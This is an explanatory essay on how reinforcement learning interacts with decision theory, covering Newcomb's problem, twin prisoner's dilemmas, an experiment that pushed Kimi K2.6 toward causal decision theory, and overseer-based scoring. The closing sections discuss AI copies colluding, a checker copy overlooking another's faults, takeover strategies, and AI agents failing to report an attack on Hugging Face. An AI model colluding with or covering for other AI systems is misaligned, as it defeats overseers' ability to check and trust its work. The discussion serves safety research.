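The best policy is therefore to take one box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever p is. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 gets 9 on average from one box and 14 from two, so it takes both boxes more often. When p has fallen to 0.5, the averages are 5 and 10, and at 0.1 they are 1 and 6. A learner that adjusts its probabilities gradually ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

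Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this for value-based learners, which estimate a Q-value for each act. Suppose such a learner eventually takes only the acts with the highest Q-values, and its Q-values become accurate for whatever policy it converges to. Then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which it takes only acts that are best given that it is following that policy. If some other act were better under the final policy, that act would have a higher Q-value and the learner would move away from the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

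Some philosophers treat ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice. Wolfgang Schwarz assumes that supporters of CDT should accept a version of it, and that an agent should stay undecided when no act meets it. Death in Damascus is such a case, because Death will be in whichever city the man settles on. If Death can predict only the man's probabilities, choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy, and also the best one.

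A ratifiable policy isn't always the best available, even without a conflict between EDT and CDT. In one of Bell and colleagues' games, the agent has to match an opponent who uses the same policy. Each gets a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that switched to A while its opponent stayed with B would get 0, so a learner can get stuck with a reward of 1.

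### Learners that never settle

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner converges. A common design takes the act with the highest Q-value except for occasional experiments. It can't converge in Death in Damascus, because it never gives the two cities equal probability. Another common design, softmax, gives higher-valued acts a higher probability, and its probabilities become more sensitive to differences in value over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, so that the best policy goes there two-thirds of the time. Softmax reliably converged to that policy if the sensitivity increased slowly enough.

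Both designs seemed to cycle forever in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10, a win scores 1, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. Bell and colleagues suspect the designs can't converge in this game, but haven't proved it.

Failing to converge can even help in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the learner that experiments only occasionally starts by taking one box. Its rare experiments with both boxes pay about 15, so two-boxing eventually looks better. But when it switches, the predictor starts leaving the opaque box empty, and two-boxing pays about 5. The learner's estimate for two-boxing soon drops below 10, and it goes back to one box. It can continue like this indefinitely without settling on a policy, taking one box nearly all the time and earning almost 10. Bell and colleagues' results about long-run frequencies are consistent with this.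 If the learner had started by taking both boxes, its experiments with one box would have paid almost nothing, and it would have kept taking both, earning about 5.

### Why the two results differ

Oesterheld's argument and Bell and colleagues' theorem are compatible because the predictors track different things. When the predictor tracks the act, a round in which the agent takes one box is usually a round in which the predictor expected that. When it tracks the policy, the prediction is the same on average whichever way the random draw goes. Once p is fixed, the act provides no further evidence about the box, so

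E[R | a, p] = E[R | do(a), p]

An evidential decision theorist who knew her own p would therefore also take both boxes. This is the tickle defence again, with p in place of the urge.

If she didn't know p, the act would be evidence again. Suppose an engineer keeps a log of two equally long periods, one with p at 0.9 and one with p at 0.1, but doesn't record which rounds belong to which period. The averages in the combined log are

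one-boxing: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

two-boxing: 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8

An offline learner that used this log would take one box. The old policy is a hidden confounder because it influenced both the act and the contents of the box, and the learner compares acts in the same way as the learner that abstained from smoking. That way of comparing acts was a mistake in the smoking survey because the new policy had no influence on the lesion. Here it leads to a good outcome because the predictor will also examine the new policy, find that it always takes one box, and put the 10 in the box.

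A learner can also get the 10 by scoring whole policies instead of single acts. If it used one value of p for a thousand rounds, recorded its average earnings, then tried another value, it would find that the average rises with p. Bell and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including Oesterheld's, usually assign values to whatever the agent chooses, which may be a policy. Their own learners choose policies but assign values to acts.

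### Training Kimi against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested whether this kind of training changes a language model's opinions as well as its moves. The model, Kimi K2.6, played one-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Many of the games had the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma in the last section, where a lone defector gets 2. In others, a lone defector got 10.

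The 32 prompts disguised the game in various ways. In one, two stallholders decide whether to keep their prices or cut them. In another, the model writes a haiku, and cooperating means mentioning a river. No prompt used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation.

For each prompt, Kimi wrote a group of 16 responses. The researchers scored each one by what its move would earn on average against the other moves in the group, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. If a fraction c of a large group cooperates, the scores in the basic game are

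cooperating: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

defecting: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

group average: c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c

When 90 per cent cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.8, a defector 1.8 and the group 0.9 on average. Training therefore makes defection more likely. This happens at every value of c between 0 and 1, so c keeps falling, and the average score falls too. As in Newcomb's problem, each change improves the model's results against the copies as they were before the change, but then the copies change too.

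Defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whether or not the average is subtracted, so the subtraction doesn't cause this. It mainly reduces random variation in training. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this training method, which adjusts response probabilities directly instead of learning Q-values, but the arithmetic gives the same result.

Training converged after 70 steps. In a sample response to the market-stall problem from the first step, Kimi considered slashing its price, but reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice and kept the standard price. In the sample from the last step, Kimi still noted that the other stall would reason identically, but concluded that it couldn't influence a simultaneous choice and slashed its price.

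The researchers also asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract, so the change wasn't limited to the kind of game Kimi was trained on.

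It isn't clear that Kimi acquired a settled theory, though. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, it said yes in none of 20 responses before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no in all 20 responses both before and after training. It seemed to reason its way to the majority view on LessWrong that cooperation is rational. One commenter suggests that Kimi may simply associate CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas, so that rewarding either makes the other more likely.

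Defecting in these games doesn't require CDT either. Suppose Kimi followed EDT and thought every value of c equally likely. Its own cooperation would then raise its estimate of c from 1/2 to 2/3, and its defection would lower it to 1/3:

E[U | cooperate] = 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

E[U | defect] = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

So it would defect. It would cooperate if it were sure that its copies always acted as it did, since it would then compare 1 with 0. According to the paper's footnote on this point, an evidential decision theorist who had measured its own c exactly would defect, like the one who knew her p.

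The researchers stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible. They simplified the games so that they could observe the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on anything so close to the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. More ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT much more weakly, although companies may do far more of it. Later training might easily reverse the change.

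More capable models tend to favor CDT less, and one of DTBench's creators takes this as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of this kind of training.

### When somebody else does the scoring

An agent's reward often comes from an overseer, a person or another program that judges what the agent did, rather than from the outcome itself. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks what happens if the overseer and the agent follow different decision theories. The overseer tries to estimate how much utility the act produced, and the agent tries to get a high score.

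Newcomb's problem can be set up with the usual prizes of $1 million and $1,000 and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent got, it uses that amount as the score and doesn't have to estimate anything. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory. An evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one, while a causal agent takes both.

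Now suppose that somebody invests the money out of sight and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who uses EDT gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because doing so causes a higher score. If the overseer uses CDT and thinks the million is there with probability m, its scores are

one box: 1,000,000 × m

both boxes: 1,000,000 × m + 1,000

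and even an evidential agent takes both.

To prove this, let R be the score and U the utility. If the observed outcome determines the overseer's estimate of U, averaging the score over the possible outcomes gives the agent's own expected utility. An evidential agent then has E[R | a] = E[U | a], and a causal one has E[R | do(a)] = E[U | do(a)]. If the overseer bases the score only on the act, E[R | a] and E[R | do(a)] are equal, so the agent's choice depends on the overseer's formula and not on the agent's own decision theory.

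An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that once the agent has taken one box, the million is probably there, so E[U | a] is the most accurate estimate of what the agent got. But if she uses that estimate as the score, she trains the agent to choose as EDT recommends. To train it to make the choices CDT recommends, she has to give scores that she considers inaccurate.

The result covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Real overseers may base their scores on both the act and part of the outcome, in which case Oesterheld advises making sure that the agent's and the overseer's decision theories are both the intended ones. A designer who wants the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer give the score before seeing any results. This makes scores less accurate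 and may slow learning.

The same problem could bring back the smoking-lesion mistake in an online learner. Suppose an overseer scores each choice by the average return of the people in the survey who made it, instead of waiting to see who gets cancer. The learner would then abstain from smoking, as the offline one does, no matter how many of its own choices it learned from. Learning from its own choices removes the mistake only if the rewards depend on what actually happens, or if the overseer doesn't make the mistake.

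### Smoking and cooperating

Training can remove the smoking-lesion mistake by comparing acts while holding the learner's policy fixed. This comparison ignores a correlation that the learner can't use in the smoking problem, but when the learner plays against a copy, it also ignores that a more cooperative policy would make the copy more cooperative. Such training may therefore produce a policy that smokes and also defects against its copies.

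It doesn't have to, because a learner that compares whole policies can avoid both problems. Let s be how often a policy smokes, p how often it takes one box, and c how often it cooperates with a copy in the basic game. The average returns are

smoking: −34 + 10s

Newcomb's problem: 5 + 5p

game against a copy: c

Each is highest when the share is 1. Scoring whole policies therefore favours FDT's answers. An evolutionary method can do this by making small random changes to a model's weights, letting each version play against its own copies, and moving towards the versions that score well. Commenters on the Kimi experiment discuss this method, and one expects it to select for cooperation if the numbers are right. Bell and colleagues mention another approach, a network that learns to predict the reward of an entire policy, but say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

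A simpler fix is to score each player on the sum of both players' points. Cooperating then earns 1 + c on average and defecting earns c, so ordinary training favours cooperation. But this changes the game, so a causal decision theorist who cared about the total would cooperate too, and such training would not teach a model to take one box.

### Would losing cooperation be bad?

One reason to call it a loss is that trained copies that defect get 0 each when they could have had 1. The Kimi researchers also worry that agents following CDT may be more likely to fight "multiagent turf wars", which could destabilise a company's internal security. They think such agents also miss some ways of avoiding very bad outcomes.

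Supporters of FDT go further and call the defection irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that they judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and that FDT recommends cooperating (staying silent) in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. *Can you control the past?* defends a similar idea using two identical, deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. Whatever one does, the other does too, so in a sense each "controls" the other's choice without causing it. Kimi's copies are less tightly linked, because each samples its own response, so two copies can choose differently.

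Defenders of CDT reply that poor results don't always reflect poor decisions. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. On this view, people who take one box end up richer because the predictor gave them a better choice to make, not because they chose better. Wells also constructs a different problem in which poor results are supposed to count against EDT.

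This is a reasonable defence of a player whose box the predictor has already filled or left empty. It is less useful to an engineer, because she chooses how to train the policy and the predictor responds to that policy. She can still prefer getting 10 to getting 5, even if each of the learner's choices was rational once the boxes were in place.

Some people think it would be safer if copies couldn't cooperate in this way. The Kimi researchers note that AI systems secretly working against their developers might find some takeover strategies harder if they followed CDT. One commenter describes reinforcement learning's push towards CDT as one of its few properties that make AI safer by default. For example, a copy that followed CDT and was asked to check another copy's work would be less inclined to overlook a problem just because it hoped its own checker would do the same.

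That protection may be weak in practice, because agents can also collude for causal reasons, such as a shared reward. Another commenter objects that agents trained to complete a task as a team would learn not to harm one another, and notes that none of the AI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported it. A developer who rewards whole teams to prevent infighting could therefore lose the protection even if every agent still reasons as CDT recommends.
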